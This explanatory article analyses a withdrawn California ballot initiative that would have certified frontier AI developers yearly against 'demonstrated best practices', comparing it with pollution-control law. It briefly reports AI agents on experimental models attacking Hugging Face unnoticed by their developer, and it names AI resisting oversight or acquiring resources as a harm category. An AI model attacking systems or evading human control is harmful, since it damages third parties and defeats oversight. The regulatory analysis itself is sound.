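# Protection plans and annual certification for AI developers: how a regulator could review them against "demonstrated best practices"

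## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Protection plans with annual certification are a proposed way to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Each developer would write a plan showing how it prevents, mitigates or compensates for the harms its systems may cause. Once a year, a regulator would review the plan and certify the developer if the plan met "demonstrated best practices", meaning practices that at least one regulated developer had already used successfully and that others of comparable size could feasibly copy. No regulator has run such a scheme for AI. The most complete written version is California initiative 25-0034, which would have created a seven-member California AI Safety Commission (the Commission) to review the plans. Alexander Oldham, a private citizen, filed the initiative in December 2025 and withdrew it in February 2026, before it reached voters.

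The scheme responds to a basic difficulty. A regulator of AI has to judge safety measures that only the developers fully understand.

### What a regulator can and cannot see

Most outsiders who assess AI systems work from public information and public products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that this information rarely answers the questions that matter: under what exact conditions a company ran a test, whether the result holds outside the test, and whether the company softened or left out bad findings. Publishing more would help only up to a point. Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, since a full description of a safeguard can help people break it, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret.

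A regulator may not know which systems exist, because developers use some models only inside their own companies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the circular problem that results. An agency needs facts about a model's computing power, abilities and uses to show that the law covers it, but cannot compel a company to provide those facts until it has shown this. Oldham's (2026) initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would have partly addressed the problem by requiring every company that met the definition to come forward, register and describe its systems.

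Developers do not always know what their own systems are doing, either. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. California sued OpenAI that November. Much of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is allegation, but it cites OpenAI's own account that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

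Even with better access, the regulator would lack a standard to judge developers against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, found limited evidence on how well developers' risk management works in practice and no established way to check, before a release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) lists the lack of widely adopted technical standards and certification regimes among the obstacles to regulating AI, along with the conflict between trade secrets and auditing. Borrowing a standard is therefore appealing, because a regulator that cannot write a good one from scratch can look for the firm with the best practice and hold the others to it.

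### Disclosure, audit, certification and licensing

Governments have several tools for dealing with firms that know more than the government does. Disclosure requires a firm to publish facts and leaves readers to judge them. A cereal box must list the sugar inside, for example, but the cereal can be sold however much it contains. In an audit, an outsider checks whether a firm's claims are true or whether the firm meets some standard, much as a surveyor inspects a house so that the buyer doesn't have to rely on the seller's brochure. Brundage and colleagues want audits for AI companies, which they describe as otherwise "grading their own homework".

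With certification, an authority declares that a firm has met a standard, which gives the firm some advantage. A farmer without an organic certificate can still sell carrots, but not as organic. A licence, by contrast, is permission to do something that is illegal without it. Even a good driver can't legally drive without a driving licence.

Oldham's text relied mainly on the first three. Plans would have been public except for trade secrets, outside evaluators would have helped with audits, and the Commission would have issued certificates. An uncertified company could have kept running its existing systems and even expanded them. But it would have had to give 45 days' notice instead of the 14 required of a certified company, and the Commission could have delayed it for up to 180 days.

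The January version called for annual certification rather than licensing. The December draft had included a power to "license AI companies", according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025). The January version was still close to licensing in one respect, because the Commission could have chosen to require its approval in advance for the riskiest expansions.

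AI also changes so quickly that a yearly certificate may be out of date before it is renewed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. To address this, Oldham proposed requiring companies to update their plans before every significant expansion as well as every year, which helps only if the definition of "significant" covers the changes that matter.

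### Relative and absolute standards

An absolute standard sets a level of acceptable risk that applies to everyone, whatever other people do. The drink-driving limit is one example, because a driver over the limit is breaking the law even if everyone else drank more. A relative standard is based on what the best performer already does, as when a teacher marks every essay against the best one in the class. This standard is demanding when the best essay is good, but when every essay is bad, the best one still gets top marks.

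Demonstrated best practices are a relative standard, so the regulator doesn't have to decide how much risk from AI is tolerable, a question with no settled answer. A company can also hardly call a measure impossible when a competitor of similar size is already taking it. But the standard doesn't help when every company is weak in the same area. Under Oldham's text, the Commission could not have delayed a company for weakness in an area where no company had shown superior practice. Separate emergency powers, mainly for catastrophic harm and imminent loss of control, came closer to an absolute standard.

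A practice counts as a "demonstrated best practice" only if some developer has "successfully implemented" it, so someone still has to decide what success means. That judgement is hard because there is so little evidence on which safety practices work, and a regulator could end up rewarding the measures that are easiest to show.

AI companies already use versions of both approaches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk thresholds, which are limits that trigger action when a model crosses them. It also describes companies that consider "marginal risk", the danger a new model adds to that posed by existing models. Because the baseline moves as new models are released, a series of small increases, each tolerable compared with the last, can add up to a large one.

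### External cost and regulatory capture

An external cost is one that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. When a bar makes money by playing music until three in the morning, its neighbours lose sleep. The owner does not have to compensate them, and so has too little reason to turn the music down.

Oldham based the whole initiative on this idea. The text treats every harm it covers as an external cost, compares AI developers to polluters, and concludes that those who cause harm should pay for it. The state has since used similar language. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit against OpenAI, says the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from the company's experiments.

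The comparison with pollution fits some harms better than others. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company is plainly harmed by someone else's decision. A worker who loses a job to cheaper software is also harmed, but economists usually treat losses caused by prices and competition differently from pollution, because customers gain from the same change. One can still argue that developers owe displaced workers compensation, but that is a question of fairness, which the comparison with pollution does not settle.

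Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions favor the interests of some or all of the firms it regulates over the public's. It can happen without bribery. A restaurant inspector who learned about kitchens mainly from the chefs of the biggest restaurant group in town, and who hopes to work there one day, may go easy on that group without noticing. Certification by comparison could lead to capture in two ways. The regulator depends on developers for its knowledge, as any AI regulator would. It must also choose whose practice counts as best, which favors the chosen firm because its rivals must pay to meet a standard it already meets.

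### California initiative 25-0034

Oldham submitted the first text on 1 December 2025. According to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), Oldham had never worked on a political campaign and drafted the measure using chatbots instead of lawyers for legal help. The measure was one of five AI initiatives that Californians and companies had filed by early December. Oldham also proposed a second, which would have set up a commission to hold AI companies to their promises to serve the public.

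The amended text followed on 5 January 2026, and the state cleared it for signatures on 4 February. The California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026) gave Oldham until 3 August to collect 546,651 signatures, five per cent of the votes cast for governor in 2022. Oldham gave up within weeks, amid a dispute with OpenAI over who stood behind the measure. Hackeling (2026), in *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection*, a memorandum to county election officials, recorded the withdrawal on 26 February. (The number 2011 was the state's tracking number.)

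A protection plan under the January text had to address five harm categories:

- job losses and the costs that follow from them
- safety risks, including physical injury, cyberattacks and biological threats
- loss of human control, as when a system resists oversight or acquires resources on its own
- threats to democracy, such as the manipulation of elections or public debate
- dangerous concentration of economic, informational or political power

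The official summary for petition sheets, the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), is much less detailed. It lists three of the five categories and calls the document a "safety plan". Voters reading it would have learned that the Commission would publish best practices and could limit a company's expansion if its plan was inadequate. The summary leaves out certification and the most unusual part of the design, which is that a delay depended on a comparison with a certified competitor.

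California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers and voters on costs, reviewed the text in January. Its *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) put the state's costs at probably tens of millions of dollars a year. The office expected fees, assessments and penalties on the regulated companies to generally cover them. That looks plausible, since the text capped the yearly assessment at $20 million per company, and three companies at the cap would have brought in $60 million. The office stressed that much was uncertain, including how many companies the measure would cover, how the Commission would use its powers and how much of the text would survive in court. Companies might also have changed their research or investment in California, with an uncertain effect on tax revenue. The estimate covers only government spending, not what developers would have spent on safeguards or on compensating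 displaced workers, which could have been far more.

The proposal, written by a first-time author and later withdrawn, is worth studying because it specifies the whole mechanism: who must file, what a plan has to cover, what counts as good enough, how long a certificate lasts, and what happens to a company without one. Critics can compare each of those steps with experience elsewhere, which they cannot do with a general call for certification.

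Parts of it also resemble law now in force. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, known as SB 53 and in effect since 1 January 2026, large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to "industry-consensus best practices", among other standards. This is similar to Oldham's standard, but a consensus changes when most of the industry does, whereas a single developer could have raised the standard under the initiative. SB 53 also does not require anyone to certify the frameworks. The law may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed the act, now wanted a tougher one.

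### Where evidence can come from

No Commission ever convened, so there are no results from its certificates to study. The evidence comes from related areas, and each kind is relevant to a different part of the question.

- Legal and economic analysis can work out what a standard set by the best performer rewards, such as whether a leading firm gains or loses by revealing a better practice, and where courts might object. It cannot give the size of any effect.
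- Controlled studies compare firms that had to write plans, or undergo audits or accreditation, with similar firms that did not. They are the best evidence on cause and effect. But they come from other industries, where inspectors often know what a harm looks like and how to count it.
- California already reviews wildfire plans from power companies and issues them yearly safety certificates, and large American banks file plans for their own orderly failure. Regimes like these show what happens to plans and certificates over many years, including after disasters. When a whole industry falls under the same rule, though, it is hard to tell how it would have fared without one.
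- The safety plans that AI developers already publish show whether a regulator would find practices worth copying, in a form that allows comparison. They are the companies' own descriptions and do not prove that anyone follows them.
- Measurements of harm bear on whether a regulator could tell a good plan from a bad one by its results and, for job losses, whether it could assign a share to one developer. Catastrophes that have not happened leave little to measure.
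- Cases of regulatory capture, interviews and data on people's careers show the routes by which firms come to steer their regulators. Researchers tend to pick cases because something went wrong, so the cases are a poor guide to how often it happens.

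## How the plan and certification would work, step by step

Oldham's text covers companies that do substantial frontier AI work in California, are large by at least two of six measures, and control a model above a capability threshold that the Commission would set. Such a company enters the scheme by registering, and has until 90 days after the law's start or 60 days after it first meets the definition, whichever is later. It submits its corporate structure, the names of its top executives, a description of its systems and its California operations, its current safety practices and a first protection plan. It doesn't have to switch anything off in the meantime, because the rules on certification and expansion apply only to expansions after registration.

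Companies might have had to write their first plans before there was a Commission to consult or a list of best practices to follow. The law was to take effect the day after voters approved it, and the Commission then had 180 days to open. Had the measure passed on 3 November 2026, the first plans would have been due on 2 February 2027, but the Commission might not have opened until 3 May. The Attorney General was to collect registrations in the meantime.

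The "day after" start date was also a mistake. Under the California Constitution, an initiative takes effect on the fifth day after the Secretary of State files the official statement of the vote, and its text can set a later date but not an earlier one. The next-day start was the older rule. In the California Secretary of State's 2018 voter guide, supporters of a change argued that the old rule caused confusion when officials had not yet certified a result. The error would have moved every deadline by a harmless few weeks, but it is one of several. According to SFist, Oldham intended only to raise awareness, not to run a serious campaign.

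### What goes into a plan

The plan must show how the company prevents, mitigates or compensates for harm in each of the five categories, and the duty differs by category. For job losses, the company can pay compensation instead of preventing the loss. For safety risks, it must take preventive measures and repair any harm that still occurs. It must keep humans in effective control of its systems, to a degree that rises with their capability and autonomy. It must guard against the use of its systems to undermine democracy. On concentration of power, it must keep governance "distributed" and avoid deployments that concentrate power dangerously. This last duty is the hardest to picture in a written plan, because any successful company gains economic power and the text gives no measure of how much is too much.

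Companies can redesign a system, restrict its use, offer services to the people it affects, or pay them. They can also supply AI services that offset the harm, and as AI improves, these services can replace payments if they work equally well. For example, a company whose software displaced bookkeepers might offer them an AI tutor instead of a retraining grant. The Commission would have to decide whether the tutor makes up for a lost salary. To help it decide, the text requires measurable outcomes, and the Commission may insist on monitoring or outside verification.

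Every obligation the Commission imposes has to satisfy nexus and proportionality, with extra rules of proof for job losses. The Commission also can't reject a plan merely because its safeguards cover only California, provided they protect Californians equally well. A developer could easily limit a filter for fake election videos to California, but it is hard to imagine a California-only safeguard against a model escaping its developer's control.

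The Commission may publish trade secrets from companies' plans only in summary or with the details removed. This exception matters more here than in an ordinary disclosure law because the scheme depends on companies copying each other. A company could be held to a standard whose working details are a competitor's trade secrets.

### How the Commission would judge a plan

The text lists five things that the Commission must consider when it reviews a plan or a notice of expansion:

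- how large and how likely each harm is
- how effective and credible the proposed measures are
- what other covered companies have shown to be feasible
- whether the benefits of an expansion are in proportion to the harm that remains
- the company's record of compliance and of reducing harm

Of the five criteria, only the third compares companies with one another. The fourth is close to an absolute standard, since a company's remaining harm can be too large even when every competitor's is larger. But certification depends on a separate test of whether the company meets demonstrated best practices in each harm category, and the text doesn't explain how the five criteria affect that test. A company that matches the best available defence against cyberattacks, but still leaves a serious danger, would do badly on the fourth criterion and pass the certification test. The certification clause is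 the more specific of the two, so the company would probably get its certificate.

The company that pioneers a demonstrated best practice doesn't need a certificate. The Commission has to publish a list of these practices at least once a year, but elsewhere the text requires it to set best-practice "standards" by regulation. It is unclear whether each year's list would need the full rulemaking procedure or only an announcement. A long procedure could make it hard for the list to keep up with AI.

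The Commission must also create safe harbours, which are specific methods that automatically count as compliance in a harm category. It might decide, for instance, that paying a fixed sum into a retraining fund for each displaced worker is enough. Companies don't have to use a safe harbour and can propose an alternative, such as wage insurance. The Commission considers whether the alternative protects the same interest, whether anyone can verify that it works, and how it compares with the established methods. If a new method proves effective, the Commission may add it to the safe harbours.

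The effect of using a safe harbour is less clear. Safe harbours appear in the part of the text on mitigation, while best practices appear in the part on certification, and no clause connects the two. If using a safe harbour in all five categories is enough to earn a certificate, the scheme contains a fixed standard that doesn't rise when a competitor does better. If it isn't enough, a company can comply fully in every category and still be uncertified.

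### The one-year certificate

A certificate lasts a year and is renewable on "continued compliance". That could mean compliance with the list of best practices under which the company first qualified, or with the newest list. Under the first reading, a company could renew every year without improving its practices, even as other companies improved theirs. The second reading fits better with Oldham's stated purpose of pushing all companies towards the leaders' practices, but it also means a company could lose its certificate because a competitor improved.

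The text sets no deadline for the decision to certify. This is a strange omission, because other steps have deadlines of 15 or 30 days, and expansions, though nothing else, are approved automatically if the Commission is late. A company could file an excellent plan in February, hear nothing by December, and spend the whole year on the slower track with the companies whose plans were poor.

The same thing could happen at renewal, though other regulators have a standard solution. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs US federal agencies, a company that applies for renewal on time keeps its old licence until the agency decides. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 76.55 Timely renewal* (1997) sets a similar rule for certificates of compliance at uranium enrichment plants. Oldham's text has no equivalent, so a developer's certificate could lapse simply because the Commission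 was busy. The Commission could perhaps have solved this by regulation.

During the year, the Commission may change a certificate's conditions if circumstances change materially, but it must give the company written notice and 30 days to respond. A certified company gives only 14 days' notice before an expansion, so it could complete an expansion that alarmed the Commission before the Commission was able to tighten the conditions.

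Revocation requires a finding of material noncompliance or a violation. Except in an emergency, the company gets written notice of the grounds and an opportunity for a hearing, and it can ask a court for expedited review. Under the same provision of the United States Code, federal agencies must normally also give a licence holder the chance to fix the problem first.

A company that loses its certificate can stay in business and keep selling its existing products, and its customers might not notice a change. Its next expansion moves to the slower track, where the Commission may be able to delay it. Someone who reads only Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* could get a different impression, because it describes "capability licenses", a term that doesn't appear in the January text.

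### Two tracks for an expansion

A certified company files a short notice 14 days before a capability expansion and then goes ahead. Under the ordinary procedure, only an emergency order can stop the expansion.

An uncertified company gives 45 days' notice of an expansion. The notice describes the plan, assesses the possible harms and commits the company to measures against them. The Commission may then prepare its own harm assessment, but before it objects it has to send the company a draft, allow 15 days for a response, consider the response and finalise the assessment. If the company takes all 15 days, a draft sent on day 30 leaves no time to consider the reply, so the Commission realistically has only about three weeks to assess a new frontier system.

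If the 45 days pass without an objection, a delay order or a request for more information, the law treats the expansion as approved. The limit is 30 days for expansions the Commission has classed as lower-risk. The company can then proceed, or it can first ask the Superior Court in Sacramento to confirm the approval. The court may refuse if the Commission had good cause for being late, even though the approval is supposed to be automatic. A company may also go to court over information requests that amount to a hidden refusal, so the Commission can't avoid the deadline by repeatedly asking for more information.

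A company doesn't have to notify the Commission of a change if it reasonably concludes, in writing, that the change doesn't materially raise the risk in any category. The Commission can audit that conclusion later, but a wrong conclusion is a violation only if the company reached it in bad faith. For high-risk expansions, the Commission may require companies to get its approval in advance. It's unclear from the text whether a certified company would also need that approval or could rely on the 14-day provision.

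The main benefit of a certificate is protection from delay orders. The 31-day difference between the two tracks matters less, because a company that knows its launch date can file earlier and lose nothing.

### Delay orders

The Commission can issue a delay order against an uncertified company only if it makes four written findings:

1. The company's plan has a serious weakness in one or more of the harm categories.
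2. A certified company has already shown that others of comparable scale could feasibly do better.
3. The weakness creates a material risk of harm.
4. The delay is necessary to stop the company from moving ahead of certified competitors that have better protections.

The fourth finding, the most unusual, makes the order a way to stop a careless company from overtaking a careful one. As worded, though, it lets a careless company keep going while it is still behind. If a certified competitor already sells a stronger model, an uncertified company whose new model would only match it isn't "advancing ahead" of anybody, even if its safeguards are poor and the danger is real. The text also doesn't define "ahead", and one company might have the more capable model while another has ten times as many users.

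An order must identify the deficiencies, the certified company whose practices show that a fix is feasible, the steps the delayed company must take, and an end date no more than 180 days away. The company can end the delay early by showing that it has fixed the deficiencies, and the Commission then has 30 days to act. The company can also ask a court for expedited review. Whether the Commission could issue a second order for the same expansion is uncertain. No clause forbids it, but unlimited renewals would defeat the purpose of the 180-day cap.

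A more serious gap is the unclear relationship between an "objection" and a delay order. An uncertified company may proceed if the Commission "does not object" within 45 days. Read literally, this means that if the Commission objects, with a finalised harm assessment, but can't make all four findings needed for a delay order, the objection still blocks the expansion indefinitely. An objection would then be more powerful than a delay order and much easier to issue. It makes more sense to treat an objection as a step towards an order, because otherwise the four findings and the 180-day cap would be pointless. The Legislative Analyst's Office seems to have read the text this way, since it described the power to delay as available "in limited circumstances". But Oldham also gave the Commission a general power to "condition" expansions, without explaining when it applies, and a determined Commission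 might have tried to use that instead.

### An example with three companies

Suppose voters had passed the measure and three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, were planning to launch more capable models in 2028. Alder received its certificate on 10 January, but Birch and Cedar don't have one. All three file their notices on 1 March.

Alder launches on 15 March. The Commission looks at Birch's notice, sees nothing it wants to pursue, and lets the 45 days run out, so Birch launches on 15 April.

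Cedar's new model can work unattended for days, and its plan includes no tested way to shut the model down. On 20 March the Commission sends Cedar a draft harm assessment. Cedar replies on 4 April, the last day it can. The Commission finalises the assessment and issues a delay order on 15 April. The Commission finds that Cedar's plan is materially inadequate on loss of human control, and that Alder, a company of similar size, runs a shutdown drill every month. It also finds that Cedar's weakness creates a material risk, and that Cedar would overtake Alder without a delay. The order runs for the full 180 days.

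| Company | Status | Notice filed | Earliest launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Certified | 1 March | 15 March | 14 days |
| Birch | Uncertified, no objection | 1 March | 15 April | 45 days |
| Cedar | Uncertified, delay order | 1 March | 12 October | 225 days |

Cedar can shorten its wait by building and demonstrating a shutdown procedure. If it demonstrates the procedure on 1 June, the Commission has until 1 July to act, and a launch on 1 July would mean a wait of 122 days. The order therefore gives Cedar a strong reason to copy Alder quickly, as the scheme is designed to do.

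Suppose that in September the Commission finds that Alder stopped running its drills in the spring, and revokes its certificate after a hearing. Alder keeps selling the model it launched in March, but has to give 45 days' notice for its next one, like the others. Because no developer is certified any more, the Commission can't issue a new delay order against Alder, Birch or Cedar. The text doesn't cover what happens to Cedar's existing order, which was based on Alder's example.

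### Emergency orders

Emergency orders apply to certified and uncertified companies alike and don't depend on any comparison. To issue one, the Commission needs substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophic harm, an imminent loss of human control, or active circumvention of required safety controls. Until the Commission wrote its own definition, catastrophic harm would have included an imminent threat to ten or more lives, or damage that would cut off essential services to more than 100,000 Californians for over a day.

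Suspicion would not have been enough for the commission to slow or stop AI development, and a company could have asked for a court hearing within 72 hours. CalMatters (2026), apparently describing this measure, made the power sound less restricted when it reported that a commission could act if its members "suspect catastrophic risk".

An order takes effect immediately and expires within 14 days. The Commission can extend it for up to 60 days, but only after an evidentiary hearing and written findings. It is unclear whether the 60 days include the first 14, so the maximum is either 60 or 74 days. Either may be long enough to fix a faulty safeguard, but both look short for a model that nobody yet knows how to control.

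The scope of an emergency order is also uncertain. The text plainly allows the Commission to halt an expansion, but it doesn't expressly allow the Commission to switch off a system already in use, and the matching fine covers only expansions that break an order. California's more recent proposals are firmer on both points. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include baseline standards set by the state itself and authority to order an immediate shutdown.

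### When nobody holds a certificate

The ordinary delay power depends on at least one company having a certificate, and a certificate requires best practice in every category. If every company falls short in at least one category, no company has a certificate and the power can't be used.

In a different version of the example, Alder has the best safety measures but does almost nothing for displaced workers, Birch runs the best retraining programme but has weak safeguards, and Cedar is poor at both. The Commission puts Alder's safety measures and Birch's retraining on its list of best practices. Alder then fails on jobs, Birch on safety, and Cedar on both, so nobody gets a certificate. The Commission can't delay anyone because it has no certified company to point to, so even Cedar, which has the worst plan, launches after 45 days.

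How likely this is depends on how evenly companies perform across the five categories. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the three companies has a 70% chance of meeting the listed practice in any one category, independently of the rest. A given company has about a 17% chance of meeting all five. Assume also that at least one of the three meets the practice in each category, since some company must have demonstrated it. The chance that nobody qualifies is then about half. If the 70% becomes 90%, that chance falls to about 6%. A well-run company is probably good at several things at once, which would make the deadlock less likely, although preventing cyberattacks and compensating bookkeepers take very different skills.

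The deadlock is certain at the start, because the Commission can't delay anyone until it has issued its first certificate, and it has no deadline for issuing it.

I find little support for the view that this outcome is intended, because the rest of the text is full of concern about companies that fall behind in a single category. The argument for that view is that the delay power exists to stop companies from overtaking a more careful leader, so there is nothing to protect when no company leads in every category.

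The first of the four findings, for example, requires a weakness in only one.

A better solution is to rely on the definition of demonstrated best practices. At least one company must have used a listed practice successfully, and others of comparable scale must be able to use it, but it doesn't have to be the best. The Commission could therefore list a solid retraining programme that Alder already runs instead of Birch's outstanding one, and certify Alder. California courts have a rule that favors this sort of reading. In *Warner v. Kenny* (1946), a dispute over the paperwork for an initiative, the California Supreme Court held that when wording fairly allows two interpretations, one reasonable and the other absurd in its consequences, the reasonable one prevails. The drawback of this solution is a lower standard, because the list would drop to the level of the best all-round company.

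Two other ways around the problem are weaker. The Commission might issue a separate certificate for each category, so that Alder is certified for safety and Birch for jobs. The phrase "in each Harm Category" barely allows this, and it would then be unclear which company gets 14 days and which gets 45. Or a court might read "Certified company" in the second finding as any company with a better practice. But Oldham used "Certified" three times in the clauses on delay orders, so that would be closer to rewriting the text than interpreting it.

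The ban on delaying the whole industry has two sentences. The first forbids delay orders that would hold back every covered company. It adds little, because an order already requires at least one certified company, which the Commission can't delay, so the situation shouldn't arise. The second rules out delays in areas where no company has shown superior practice. This prevents the Commission from using a delay order against a danger that the whole industry neglects, however serious. The ban doesn't cover emergency orders or, it seems, the power to require advance approval for high-risk expansions. A Commission facing a deadlock would probably have relied on that approval power, and companies would have challenged it in court, arguing that it amounted to a delay order.

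The text also never defines "comparable scale." The definition of a covered company includes valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue, computing power and staff, and any of these could be the measure. A company with 600 employees and a $50 billion valuation is comparable to a giant by valuation but tiny by headcount, and its lawyers will naturally prefer headcount. Very narrow size bands would also defeat the scheme for the largest company, which would have no peer whose practice could show what was feasible for it. The Commission could have settled the question by regulation, and that regulation might have mattered as much as any list of best practices.

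### Penalties

The largest fines are for expanding in defiance of a delay order or an emergency order. They can reach 20% of all the company's California revenue during the violation, including revenue from older products. Suppose Cedar earns $4 billion a year in California, ignores its delay order and keeps its new model running for 90 days. Its California revenue over that period is about $986 million ($4 billion × 90/365), so the maximum fine is about $197 million.

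A material violation of a protection plan or of a certificate's conditions can bring a fine of up to 15% on the same basis, about $148 million in Cedar's case, so the plan is binding. For material misrepresentation to the Commission, the maximum is 10% of California revenue, with no period stated. If that means a full year's revenue, Cedar could be fined up to $400 million for misleading the Commission, twice the maximum for defying it. The Commission must consider culpability, harm, duration and cooperation when it sets any fine, so actual fines could be lower.

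The fines for not filing the notice are much smaller. Failing to file a required report costs up to $50,000 a day, or $4.5 million over 90 days, and other violations cost up to $50 million. A harm assessment begins when the Commission receives a notice, and a delay order must be based on a harm assessment. On a strict reading, a company that never files a notice can't be given a delay order, and so avoids the 20% fine. Cedar might save well over $100 million by not filing.

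Other provisions would make an unreported launch risky. Executives who knowingly authorise a violation, or fail to prevent one, are personally liable for up to $1 million each time and can lose their pay for the period. Employees, California residents and public-interest groups can sue to stop a continuing violation after giving the company 30 days to fix it. A whistleblower whose original information leads to penalties above $1 million receives 15% to 25% of what the state collects. On a $197 million fine, that is about $30 million to $49 million, which gives engineers a financial incentive to report the launch.

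Prison terms, which run from two to six years, apply only to three wilful acts: expanding in defiance of an emergency order when this creates a substantial risk of catastrophic harm, lying to the Commission about capabilities or safety mechanisms, and destroying or hiding evidence after the Commission has demanded that it be preserved. Defying an ordinary delay order is not a crime under the text.

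The largest fines are shares of California revenue, such as 20% for defying a delay order. A developer that is still raising money, or that uses its strongest model only for its own research, might have almost no such revenue, so it could defy the order and owe almost nothing.

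## Law and economics of standards set by the best performer

For more than fifty years, American regulators have based standards on what leading firms do, mostly to control pollution. Court cases about those standards show how judges might have read Oldham's "successfully implemented" and "feasible". One important difference is that the older laws, unlike the initiative, each give the regulator some way to demand more than the best firm already does.

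### Who has to demonstrate what

Under Section 111 of the Clean Air Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Standards of performance for new stationary sources*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets emission limits for new plants, such as power stations and cement works. The limits are ones a plant could meet with the "best system of emission reduction" that the agency finds "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. The statute does not specify who must have demonstrated the system or how many times.

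In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers argued that existing plants had to be able to meet a limit before the EPA could call it demonstrated. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, disagreed. It held that the EPA could project from existing technology what new plants would be able to do, as long as the projection was reasonable and not a "crystal ball" inquiry. Adler and Stawasz (2024) point out in *Defining "Adequately Demonstrated"* that the EPA has often used this freedom to look ahead. The same year, in *Essex Chemical v. Ruckelshaus*, the court upheld a limit for sulphuric acid plants on data from a single plant that consistently met it at full capacity, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1973).

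Section 112, which covers hazardous air pollutants such as mercury, has a more exact formula. According to the U.S. Code (2014), the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average that the best-performing 12% achieve. In an industry of 50 plants, that is the average of the best six. A new plant must do at least as well as the best similar plant. These minimums apply whatever they cost, as the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001). The EPA can then set a stricter limit if it finds one achievable, and it considers cost only at that stage.

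In industries with fewer than 30 plants, section 112 bases the standard on the average of the best five. That formula would work poorly for AI, because if a law covered only five developers, the average would include all of them, even the worst.

In *Southwestern Electric Power Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2019), the Fifth Circuit repeated an earlier ruling that Clean Water Act limits based on the "best available technology" must reflect the "single best-performing plant" in an industry. Where an industry's performance is "uniformly inadequate", the EPA may base a limit on technology from another industry, according to *Frequent Questions*, an archived page on the agency's website. Oldham's text would have ruled out a delay order in that situation. A commission with the EPA's power could have pointed to how banks or nuclear plants control access to dangerous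 systems, even if no AI company did anything comparable.

Workplace safety law gives the regulator even more room. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a dispute about airborne lead, the D.C. Circuit held that OSHA could impose a limit that only the most advanced plants had met, in some of their operations, some of the time. OSHA could also impose a limit that no plant had met, if it had substantial evidence that firms acting in good faith could develop the means to meet it. The limit could put some firms out of business, provided the industry survived.

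Such evidence takes a long time to assemble and defend. The court upheld most of the lead rules but told OSHA to reconsider whether they were feasible for some industries. Six of those industries challenged the new findings, and the D.C. Circuit (1991) was still reviewing them eleven years after the first decision.

Europe has the closest equivalent to Oldham's published list. Under *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), the European Commission collects data from governments, companies and environmental groups, and writes reference documents on the "best available techniques" in each industry. These documents give the range of emissions that plants using the techniques achieve. A technique qualifies if firms in the sector could use it at a viable cost, even if nobody in the EU has done so yet. An amendment adopted in 2024, which takes effect in stages,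 requires national authorities to set the strictest limit within the range that a given plant can achieve. They may also set limits stricter than the range, and must require additional measures where a separate environmental quality standard calls for them.

| Law | Whose practice sets the standard | Can the regulator demand more than any firm yet does? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 111 | A demonstrated system, possibly at one plant | Yes, by reasonable projection from existing technology |
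| Clean Air Act, section 112 | The best 12% of existing plants, or the best five in a small industry | Yes, if achievable after considering cost, and later if health requires it |
| Clean Water Act | The single best plant | Yes, using technology from another industry |
| Workplace safety law | The most advanced plants | Yes, with substantial evidence that firms can develop the means |
| EU industrial emissions law | Techniques that a sector could use at viable cost | Yes, in individual permits |
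| California initiative | One developer, if others of comparable scale could copy it | Not for a certificate or an ordinary delay order |

These laws have another advantage over the initiative. They usually set a numerical limit, such as pounds of dust per ton, based on the best firm's technology, and let other firms meet it however they like. The Commission would have had few such numbers, so it might have required companies to copy a procedure, such as a monthly shutdown drill, without knowing how much it improved safety.

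### Proof, secrecy and stale standards

*Portland Cement* also shows how a standard can go wrong when it depends on a few examples. The EPA had tested a kiln at the Dragon Cement plant in Pennsylvania and measured about 0.2 pounds of dust per ton of material fed in, below the proposed limit of 0.3. An engineer who reviewed the data for a cement company concluded that the sampling was faulty and that the true figure was about 0.4, which would have put the plant over the limit its results were supposed to justify.

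The judges sent the standard back because the EPA had released the details of the tests too late and then ignored the criticism. They didn't decide who was right, but they held that an agency shouldn't base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows.

That principle would have been awkward for the Commission. If it had listed Alder's shutdown drill as a best practice, Birch would have wanted to know how often the drill had worked, on which models and under what conditions. If Alder had called those details trade secrets, the Commission could have published only a summary. The 1973 decision concerned a federal agency, but California's rulemaking law also requires agencies to let the public see the studies and data behind a regulation.

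The EU partly solves this by letting officials who sign a confidentiality agreement see a plant's commercially sensitive data, while everyone else normally gets an anonymous version. If that version would be useless, representatives of industry and environmental groups can also sign an agreement and see the original. Hiding a plant's identity is fairly easy when an industry has hundreds of plants, but with five AI developers, a rival could probably guess whose data it was from the size of the system alone.

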